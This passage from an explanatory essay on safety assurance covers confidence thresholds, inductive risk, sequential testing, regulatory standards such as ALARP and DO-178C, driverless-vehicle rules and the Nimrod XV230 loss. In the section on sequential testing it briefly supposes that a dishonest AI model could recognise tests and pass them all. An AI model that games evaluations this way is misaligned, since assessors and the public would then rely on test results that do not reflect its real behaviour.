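If T is one in 100,000, the assessor needs about 99.91% confidence. The developers could collect more evidence to reach that level, or they could make the pump less dangerous if they turn out to be wrong about it. For example, a smaller reservoir would limit the largest possible overdose. If that reduced R(not ok) to one in 1,000, 99.1% confidence would be enough.

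*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same reasoning to global catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals do. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts that suggest dose errors in 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on correct doses.

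Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is this close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt, they add, but not eliminate it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might destroy the Earth, and concludes that the upper limit on the risk mostly reflects the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

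R(not ok) is the weak point of the formula because the assessor has to estimate the risk of a system that nobody has understood correctly. A pessimistic estimate can make the required confidence absurdly high. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the rules for airliners seem to assume that a faulty aircraft will certainly fail. On that assumption, reducing the risk to one in a billion would require 99.9999999% confidence that the aircraft has no dangerous fault, which they call "completely implausible".

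### A threshold from costs and benefits

The formula needs a risk threshold. Decision theory offers a way to calculate the required confidence from what is at stake. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) uses the example of someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater lists what happens under each choice if the ice is thick enough and if it isn't, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and picks the choice with the higher total.

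Let B be the benefit of accepting the pump if it is safe, and L the loss from accepting it if it is unsafe. Rejecting it leaves patients on their present treatment, an outcome we assign a value of zero.

| | The pump is safe | The pump is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | Gain B | Lose L |
| Reject it | 0 | 0 |

With confidence P that the pump is safe, accepting it has an expected value of P × B − (1 − P) × L. This is above zero when:

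P > L / (L + B)

Suppose a safe pump would prevent ten deaths and an unsafe one would cause 90 before anyone withdrew it. The threshold is then 90/100, or 90%. If an unsafe pump would cause 990 deaths, the threshold rises to 99%. If hospitals could detect the problem and withdraw the pump after ten deaths, the threshold would fall to 50%. A plan for withdrawing a system can therefore justify accepting it on weaker evidence, provided the plan works.

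These examples treat a death the pump causes and a death it fails to prevent as equally bad. Many people would disagree, because doctors have a special duty not to harm their patients. If causing a death is ten times as bad, the first example has an L of 900 and a threshold of about 98.9%, even though the facts about the pump are the same.

People also disagree about whose gains and losses to count. The manufacturer gets the profit while patients bear most of the harm, so the manufacturer may accept much weaker evidence than patients would. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a similar complaint about military AI. They regard a risk threshold as the level of risk a society or individual is willing to bear, and argue that because AI has no agreed thresholds, companies and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to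 democratic institutions.

The threshold becomes very strict when L is much larger than B. If L is a million times B, even a one in a million chance that the system is unsafe is enough to reject it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. One objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this is irrelevant to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that people give are far from tiny. That may be right about AI, but it doesn't explain how to handle claims that are far-fetched.

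Some statisticians doubt that assessors can justify any value for P. Abraham Wald proposed a rule for such cases, called minimax, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An assessor who applied minimax to the table above would reject every system that could do any harm, however good the evidence. Jeffrey objects that people who follow minimax act as if nature were out to get them. He admits that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but says that nobody has explained when.

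### Is sufficiency a value judgement?

If the threshold depends on L and B, then deciding that evidence is sufficient involves ethics as well as science. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument for this conclusion:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
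3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

Richard Rudner argued that people should demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. The risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis later became known as inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel.

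Jeffrey rejected the first step. Suppose tests give a 99% probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A vet vaccinating monkeys might need 90%, while a doctor vaccinating children might need 99.9%. If a scientist "accepts" that the batch is safe, the doctor will take too much risk, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet will waste good vaccine. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide what to do.

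Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% must accept the hypothesis that it is 99%, which requires another judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses, including those about probabilities, is not a scientist's job. He also acknowledged problems with his own view, including that it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability and that textbooks present the laws of physics without attaching probabilities to them.

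The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes Isaac Levi's argument that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference, such as rejecting a hypothesis when a result is significant at the 5% level. An individual scientist can then follow the standard without weighing the consequences. But somebody had to choose 5%, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels.

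Heather Douglas found that value judgements also enter before anyone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous. A pathologist who counts doubtful samples as cancer makes dioxins look more dangerous, and one who counts them as harmless makes them look safer. The pump's testers face the same problem if the limit is a 10% overdose and an imprecise instrument shows 10.2%. Whether they record a failure affects the probability they report.

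More recently, Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defended Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. A speaker at the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting in Australia, went further, arguing that advisers help choose which policies and outcomes to compare, and even help put values on them. By contrast, *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* maintained that concern for society is a reason for individual scientists not to weigh the social consequences of their work.

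Jeffrey's proposal suggests a useful division of labour for assurance cases, in which engineers report how confident they are and a regulator who answers to the public chooses the threshold. This keeps the largest value judgement away from the company that hopes to sell the pump. The smaller value judgements that Douglas described remain, and the regulator cannot follow Jeffrey's advice to scientists, because a regulator has to accept or reject the case.

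### Belief and the preface paradox

So far the threshold has applied to the top claim, but an assessor also has to decide which of the smaller claims to accept. A natural idea is that believing a claim means having confidence in it above some threshold. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) describes the same idea in assurance, where the assessor can treat a claim as true if the calculated belief in it exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.

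This idea leads to the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but apologises in the preface for the errors that must remain. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but the statements cannot all be true if the book contains an error.

Suppose a book or an assurance case makes 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 99%. The probability that all of them are true is:

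0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

An assessor with a threshold of 99% would accept each claim, even though the case probably contains at least one false claim. If the claims are not independent, the probability that all are true could be anywhere from zero to 99%.

The paradox is a problem for arguments made of deductive steps. In logic, anyone who accepts all the premises must accept the conclusion, but small doubts about the premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a four-level argument in which every claim rests on three subclaims and a sideclaim. With 99% confidence in everything at the bottom, the product rule gives less than 8% confidence in the top claim.

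An assessor can respond by demanding more confidence in the parts. To be 95% confident that 100 independent claims are all true, the assessor needs about 99.95% confidence in each. The assessor can also use a subtler rule for acceptance, such as one of Levi's rules described in *Giving Up Certainties*. Under this rule, the assessor considers whole combinations of true and false claims and rules out a combination if its probability is less than *q* times the informational value of ruling it out, where *q* is an "index of caution" from 0 to 1. The assessor then accepts whatever follows from the remaining combinations.

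Levi's rule avoids contradictions, but its conclusions can be too weak to justify a decision such as approving a pump. If 100 claims each have a probability of 99%, and every combination of true and false claims has equal informational value, even the boldest setting (*q* = 1) supports only the conclusion that no more than 14 of the claims are false.

Bloomfield and Rushby instead treat their low figures as a sign that the calculation is too pessimistic. Aircraft are very safe in practice, they say, partly because the control system corrects itself many times a second, so a small error in one cycle often disappears in the next, and partly because duplicate components can mask each other's faults. Likewise, the 37% is only the probability that the argument contains no false claim, and the system may still be safe even if a claim is false.

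The paradox also arises when a regulator approves many systems, because a threshold that seems strict for one approval may be too lax for many. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if assessors approve ten types of aircraft with 90% confidence in each, they should expect one type to have a dangerous fault. If the types are independent, the chance that all ten are free of such faults is only about 35%.

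### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

An assessor whose confidence is below the threshold can ask for more evidence instead of rejecting the system. Developers often keep testing until they have enough, which is dangerous if they choose the wrong rule for when to stop. Suppose engineers restart the count after every failure and stop once the cut-off passes 299 tests in a row. Even a cut-off that fails 1% of the time will eventually pass that many in a row, after about 1,900 tests on average, so the result proves almost nothing even though it looks like strong evidence.

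Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with the sequential probability ratio test. After each result, engineers update a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(all results so far | safe) / P(all results so far | unsafe)

If Λ rises to an upper limit, k, they accept the system. If it falls to a lower limit, they reject it. Otherwise they continue testing.

Suppose a safe cut-off fails once in 1,000 times and an unsafe one fails once in 100 times. Each success multiplies Λ by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. With k set at 20, the cut-off needs 332 successes without a failure. If it fails once, it needs about 254 more successes to make up for it.

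The engineers can check Λ after every test without being misled very often, because of a bound that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939:

P(Λ ever reaches k | unsafe) ≤ 1/k

A gambling example shows why this is true. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and whose money always equals Λ. If the cut-off is unsafe, it succeeds 99% of the time and fails 1% of the time, so on average each test multiplies the money by:

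0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.001/0.01) = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1

The game is therefore fair. A gambler who plans to stop at £20 can't reach it more than one time in 20, because otherwise the average winnings would exceed the £1 stake. However long the engineers continue, an unsafe cut-off has at most a 5% chance of reaching a ratio of 20.

The bound holds only under certain conditions:

- **Every result counts.** Leaving out failures breaks the bound, as the later section on errors of judgement discusses.
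- **The probabilities for an unsafe system are right.** In this example, the tests must be independent and must resemble real use.
- **"Unsafe" has a fixed meaning.** Here the bound covers cut-offs that fail at least once in 100 times. One that fails once in 200 times is neither "safe" nor "unsafe" by these definitions, and may well reach the limit.
- **The system stays the same.** The results for one version of an AI model do not automatically count for the next.
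- **The system does not recognise the tests.** Otherwise, as in the earlier calculation, a dishonest AI model might pass them all, however many there are.

As with any test result, confidence in a system that reaches the limit also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the tests. An assessor can combine this starting point with the cost-based threshold to choose k:

k = (L / B) / (odds of being safe before testing)

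If L is 99 times B and the system starts with a 50% chance of being safe, k is 99, which requires 508 successes in a row. If good design work has already justified 90% confidence that the system is safe, the starting odds are nine to one, so k is only 11, which requires 265 successes in a row. The assessor has to justify the 90% separately.

Statisticians still disagree about whether the reason for stopping a test affects the strength of the evidence. Suppose one engineer plans 100 tests and sees five failures, while another plans to stop at the fifth failure and reaches it on the hundredth test. Under the likelihood principle, which Bayesians accept, the two have equivalent evidence about the failure rate. *Statistics, Foundations of* explains that the standard unbiased estimates from such experiments differ, because they also depend on results that could have happened but did not. Here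 the estimates are 5/100 and 4/99. Both Bayesians and frequentists can use Wald's test, because Λ measures the evidence for Bayesians and the bound limits the error rate for frequentists.

Sometimes no feasible amount of testing can reach k. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one feasible result can change the odds. If the pump's makers can run only 100 tests, a perfect record raises Λ to about 2.5, which is well short of a limit of 20. The ceiling is different for evidence of safety and evidence of elevated risk. When harms are very rare, a clean record is almost no evidence of safety, but a single harm can still be informative. If the elevated rate is twice the acceptable one, seeing one harm roughly doubles the odds that the risk is elevated, no matter how many tests there were. An assessor should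 therefore calculate the ceiling before ordering the tests, since a result that cannot reach the threshold will have to be combined with other evidence.

### Should the threshold be a number?

People rarely write down a threshold for enough evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that assessors balance cost against confidence, but often informally, and may not state the balance. They think a calculated figure will seldom be accurate enough to settle whether the evidence is sufficient, so they expect the final decision to be an overall human judgement.

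Another reason is that people disagree about L and B. A committee may agree to approve a pump without agreeing on how many prevented deaths would justify causing one. A published threshold can also be embarrassing. A regulator that announces a threshold of 99% admits it is willing to be wrong about one system in 100, and victims' families may quote that figure after an accident.

Many industries follow standards that specify how much work to do at each level of risk, so an engineer who has done the work can stop without stating a degree of confidence. Frontier AI has no such standard, as Steve Barrett and colleagues pointed out in 2025, so developers have had to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. Often, no one has set a risk threshold either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that without guidance from regulators, estimates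 of AI risk may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

Rudner's argument is a good reason to state a number anyway. He thought that if assessors must make a value judgement, they should make it consciously and precisely, because unexamined values leave part of the scientific method out of control. Fixing a number in advance also makes it harder to relax the standard when the results are disappointing and a launch date is near, and it lets outsiders see whether a regulator treats two companies alike. Bloomfield and Rushby add that numbers help engineers decide how much effort to save on less dangerous systems.

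The opposing argument is that a numerical threshold would be applied to confidence that is not precisely defined. Nešić and colleagues note that earlier methods did not define what it means for a claim to be true or for evidence to support it. Experts who assign probabilities must then use their own definitions, so their figures are not comparable. If one assessor's 95% means the same as another's 80%, a common threshold of 90% would accept the first case and reject the second, even though both assessors are equally confident.

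An assessment can be explicit about uncertainty without reducing it to a single number. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses one scale for how likely an outcome is and a separate qualitative scale for confidence, based on the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. Readers can therefore distinguish a well-supported estimate from a guess that gives the same probability.

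Bloomfield and Rushby propose that assessors write a "sentencing statement" to accompany their decision. In it they would explain how they understand the system and the stakes, how the reasoning leads from the evidence to the claim, which doubts they explored, how they guarded against their own biases, and what evidence could have proved the case wrong. This is more informative than a bare confidence figure such as "99%", but a determined assessor could write a persuasive statement for almost any decision, especially one already made.

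A numerical threshold makes most sense for claims like the one about the cut-off, where anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether Λ reached 20. For a claim such as "the hazard list is complete", a figure of 99% mostly reflects how sure the assessor feels. The assessor can still write down, before seeing the results, which findings would lead to rejection. For the hazard list, one such finding might be a serious hazard that the developers missed but an independent team discovered.

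## How regulators and standards set the threshold

Regulators tend to define acceptable risk by a number, a legal test or a comparison with something people already accept. They mostly handle confidence by specifying how much work developers must do and who must check it, and they leave the rest to the assessor's judgement.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's main test of acceptable risk goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The Board had a defence if it was not "reasonably practicable" to secure the roof and sides. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave the risk alone only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it.

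The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) still uses this definition in its *ALARP "at a glance"*. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE treats this as the same test as "so far as is reasonably practicable", the phrase used in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

The test favours safety because a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory, and because the owner has to prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate. But its legal basis is limited. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it came long before the Act that HSE now enforces. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance since.

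HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* added numbers, dividing risks into three regions according to a person's chance of being killed in a year.

| Annual chance of death | What the owner must do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
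| Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk that low (HSE calls it "broadly acceptable" and does not usually ask for more) |

HSE set workers' upper limit near the highest risk that people in Britain's most dangerous jobs ordinarily accepted. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. Both limits are guidelines, not rigid rules. They also cover only the risk to each individual, so a plant could meet them and still be capable of killing hundreds at once. HSE therefore has a separate guideline that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should be no more than one in 5,000 a year.

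### Is the blast wall worth building?

Most industrial risks fall in the middle region, where owners have to compare costs with benefits. Suppose 20 people work in a control room beside a chemical tank, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an explosion. A blast wall would halve that chance, and the plant will run for another 25 years. (All the figures for this plant are invented.) The wall should prevent this many deaths:

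20 × 25 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.025

If the owner values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £50,000. The wall would cost £180,000 but also save an expected £40,000 in equipment damage. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, owners should subtract such savings from the cost. That leaves a net cost of £140,000, or 2.8 times the benefit.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the wall. Under ALARP, the owner must build it unless a cost 2.8 times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate, and a circular from HSE (2025) notes that the regulator's guidelines never define "gross". In evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. Under the factor for workers, the owner has to build the wall. If it cost £440,000, the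 ratio would be eight and the owner could refuse.

The calculation treats the one in 10,000 chance of an explosion as known. Suppose an explosion is three times as likely. The benefit of the £440,000 wall rises to £150,000, its net cost falls to £320,000, and the ratio is about two, so the owner should have built it. Demanding a gross disproportion gives some protection against underestimated risks, but ALARP doesn't specify how sure the owner must be of the estimate.

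### Where one in a billion comes from

The rules for airliners set a numerical limit for each kind of failure. Rushby explains that American regulations require system failures to be rarer the worse their consequences are. Catastrophic failures, which could stop the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one, however unlikely that single failure is.

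In practice "extremely improbable" means no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators' guidance derives the figure roughly like this:

1. In the past, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these accidents, or one per ten million hours.
3. New designs should be no worse than that.
4. An airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic.
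5. Dividing the one in ten million equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion.

The first two steps come from accident records, and the third is a value judgement. The fourth is a guess, which the guidance calls arbitrary. If a modern airliner with more complicated systems could fail in 1,000 such ways, the same limit would permit one catastrophe every million hours, the same rate as from all causes in the original records.

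The limit also allows more catastrophes than the words "extremely improbable" suggest. Regulators define an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the combined service life of all aircraft of the type. If a type flies 100 million hours in total, a kind of failure exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever happening, which roughly fits the definition. But 100 different kinds of failure, each at the limit, would cause about ten catastrophes on average. Airliners do much better than this, so the limit alone cannot explain their safety.

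### More work for more dangerous systems

No feasible test can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, so regulators and standards bodies accept other evidence. They demand more of it when a failure would do more harm, a practice engineers call graded assurance.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in constant use |
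|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) by working backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept one explosion in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 500 emergencies, which is in the SIL 2 range.

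For hardware that wears out, engineers can use the failure rates of the parts to calculate whether a design meets the target. Design mistakes, including all software faults, have no such rates, so the standard lists methods for avoiding them and recommends more of the methods at higher levels. For example, it makes no recommendation about using formal methods to specify SIL 1 software but "highly recommends" them for SIL 4. Engineers who leave out a highly recommended method should explain why.

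DO-178C, the aviation software guidelines, has four main levels, based on the worst effect a software failure could have. Some objectives require "independence", meaning that someone other than the author must check the work.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
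| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |

A fifth level, E, is for software that cannot affect safety, and it has no objectives. Only two objectives are unique to Level A. One is to achieve MC/DC, the demanding measure of test coverage described earlier. The other is to check any compiler-added instructions that nobody can trace to the source code.

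Aviation reached this system gradually. According to Rushby, engineers at first assessed software the way they assessed mechanical parts, with statistical tests of reliability. By the late 1970s, programs had become so complex that engineers worried about design errors. Under the original DO-178 of 1982, the rigour of development could vary with the severity of a failure, and the 1985 revision introduced three software levels.

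### Do more objectives make software safer?

From Level B to Level A, the limit on failures becomes 100 times stricter. Under DO-178C, developers must meet two more objectives, and the number that need an independent check rises by 12. Nothing in the standard shows that this extra work makes software 100 times less likely to fail, and its committee warned against inferring a failure rate from a software level.

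The best evidence that current practices work is aviation's record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. He concluded that current practices are undeniably effective but that "we do not really know why".

This record supports the guidelines as a whole, but it can't show how much the differences between levels contribute. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the failure rates of similar programs written to different levels. Even with good data, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because Level A software may also have more experienced programmers and better backup systems. People may also report Level D failures less carefully, because those failures do little harm.

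Rushby gives a more modest account of some of the objectives for reviewing a program's high-level requirements. Two objectives directly establish that the high-level requirements match those for the whole system. Five others don't, but some of them increase confidence that the reviewers did the main checks correctly. One of these is that the requirements must be verifiable, which is similar to the earlier check that a specification is testable.

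If this is right, a software level is more like a threshold for enough evidence than a failure rate. Developers of Level D software skip many checks because errors would matter less, and the software may be just as reliable as software at a higher level. This is a sensible way to divide effort, but it means that an assessor who accepts Level A software for a system with a one-in-a-billion target relies mainly on precedent to support that number.

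### How assessors reach a decision

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* is published guidance for staff who must judge whether an owner's measures are acceptable. It gives a large role to good practice. For familiar hazards, inspectors mostly compare the measures on site with those they would expect at a well-run site of the same kind. Few owners of ordinary workshops have to make a cost calculation like the one for the blast wall.

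According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, inspectors expect a fuller demonstration when the work is so unusual that good practice doesn't exist yet, or when there is a risk of disaster, as at a nuclear or petrochemical plant. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (Control of Major Accident Hazards) covers major chemical sites. The greater the danger, the more thorough the demonstration should be.

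Relying on precedent saves effort and treats owners alike. It also carries over value judgements that earlier engineers made and usually didn't record. Precedents also accumulate. Rushby notes that the American code for boilers, first issued in 1914, now has more than 16,000 pages.

Another approach is to compare a new system with an existing one. European railway law allows a company to show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, by showing that the system is similar to one with a good record, or by estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body checks how the company did this. With a comparison, nobody has to decide how many deaths are acceptable, because people have already accepted the older system. But the comparison needs a sideclaim that the two systems are alike in every way that matters, and this sideclaim is hardest to support for the new technologies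 that most need assessment.

Regulators and manufacturers negotiate much of the rest. The Federal Aviation Administration consults the manufacturer of a new airliner, then sets the "certification basis", the list of rules that apply. The agency can add special conditions where existing rules fall short, as it did to protect the data networks on the Boeing 787. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance. It may depart from DO-178C if it can explain why its alternative meets the objectives.

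This agreement, like a threshold fixed in advance, is hard to relax later. But the company that will profit from approval helps choose the evidence, and different officials may agree to different terms. Under the 1985 version of DO-178, manufacturers and agencies often argued over which documents were necessary, and the answer could vary between agencies.

Rushby worries about this kind of variation in assurance cases. Many experts scrutinise an industry's guidelines, but perhaps only the developers and one regulator will review a case written from scratch for a single system. He recommends that industries agree on argument templates for each developer to adapt.

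### The careful and competent driver

Regulators have little established good practice to draw on for automated cars, and no long accident record from which to derive a target like the one for airliners. They have chosen a good human driver as the benchmark, and they expect manufacturers to argue in a safety case that their cars meet it.

The American standards organisation UL wrote the main standard for such cases, UL 4600. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many topics for the argument to address and requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a pass mark for safety, so the developer has to propose one and defend it.

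On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version is for places such as the European Union, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. The other also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The first version is not yet in force and, under a United Nations notice (2026), takes effect six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

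New global rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to have an audited system for managing safety, show that their simulations are credible, monitor their vehicles on the road and record data for investigators (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft rules. The safety case's top claim is that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk, a standard the EU had already applied in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The draft sets no numerical limits on performance, and session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that this was deliberate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety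 management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

The general standard for automated driving systems is a level of safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard. They may compare the vehicle with a model of a good driver, check it against a list of good behaviours, or combine the two, and the authority should not presume that any approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with different evidence.

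Britain's Law Commissions suggested three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes the first, in a draft released for consultation in June. The department considers this stricter than a standard based on the average driver, because that average includes people who drive drunk, distracted or tired.

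Some people wanted a numerical threshold, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department objected mainly because small early fleets will not drive far enough to show whether they meet it. It also found it hard to choose a fair benchmark, since risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive only after the vehicles are in use, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

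The draft relies on behaviour that an examiner can observe, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. In an assurance case, this argument step would need a sideclaim that is hard to support, that good behaviour in the assessment predicts good behaviour everywhere else. Driving examiners can make that assumption about people because someone who drives well for 40 minutes in ordinary traffic will almost certainly recognise a school bus.

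The assumption is less safe for software. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Yet the Department for Transport cites research by Waymo in which the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. A fleet can be much safer overall than the average human driver and still do things that no careful driver would. An assessor who looks only at crashes might therefore accept a fleet that an assessor who looks only at behaviour might reject.

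California combines a fixed amount of testing with a safety case. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to launch a commercial service (the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). If a type of failure never happens in 50,000 miles, the company can be 95% confident only that it happens less than once in about 17,000 miles. Deaths on American roads are thousands of times rarer than that, so the rest of the safety case has to support any claim about them.

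In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV asks for a comprehensive description of the safety case, including how the evidence supports it, but not for all the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. An assessor can use a good description to find a gap in the reasoning, but not to detect that a test report leaves out failures. The department also declines to prescribe a standard, because no single one covers automated driving. It has some protection if it accepts a weak case, since it can later restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its vehicles drive.

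Federal rules for self-driving vehicles could rely on either safety cases or objective tests. The SELF DRIVE Act would have manufacturers certify their own vehicles against a safety case and let companies deploy up to 90,000 of them, compared with 2,500 now. According to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026), the bill passed a House subcommittee in February by 12 votes to 11. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal road safety agency, instead wants objective tests of driving behaviour, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. Such tests would settle whether a vehicle complies, but the agency would still have to judge, when choosing the tests, how well passing them predicts safe driving.

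## How the judgement of sufficiency goes wrong

Any of these approaches can fail if the people applying them have already decided that the system is safe. The best-documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF).

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling, run back along the fuselage into a compartment, and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that quite possibly nothing on the aircraft broke. The valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it both worked as designed.

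BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Several statements in the finished case were wrong.

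| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the affected area. | The area had no such system. |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler than the air inside them. | The insulation had gaps, some sections had none, and some of the rest was in poor condition. |
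| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006. |

People who flew or maintained Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors, but the operators at RAF Kinloss did not know the safety case existed.

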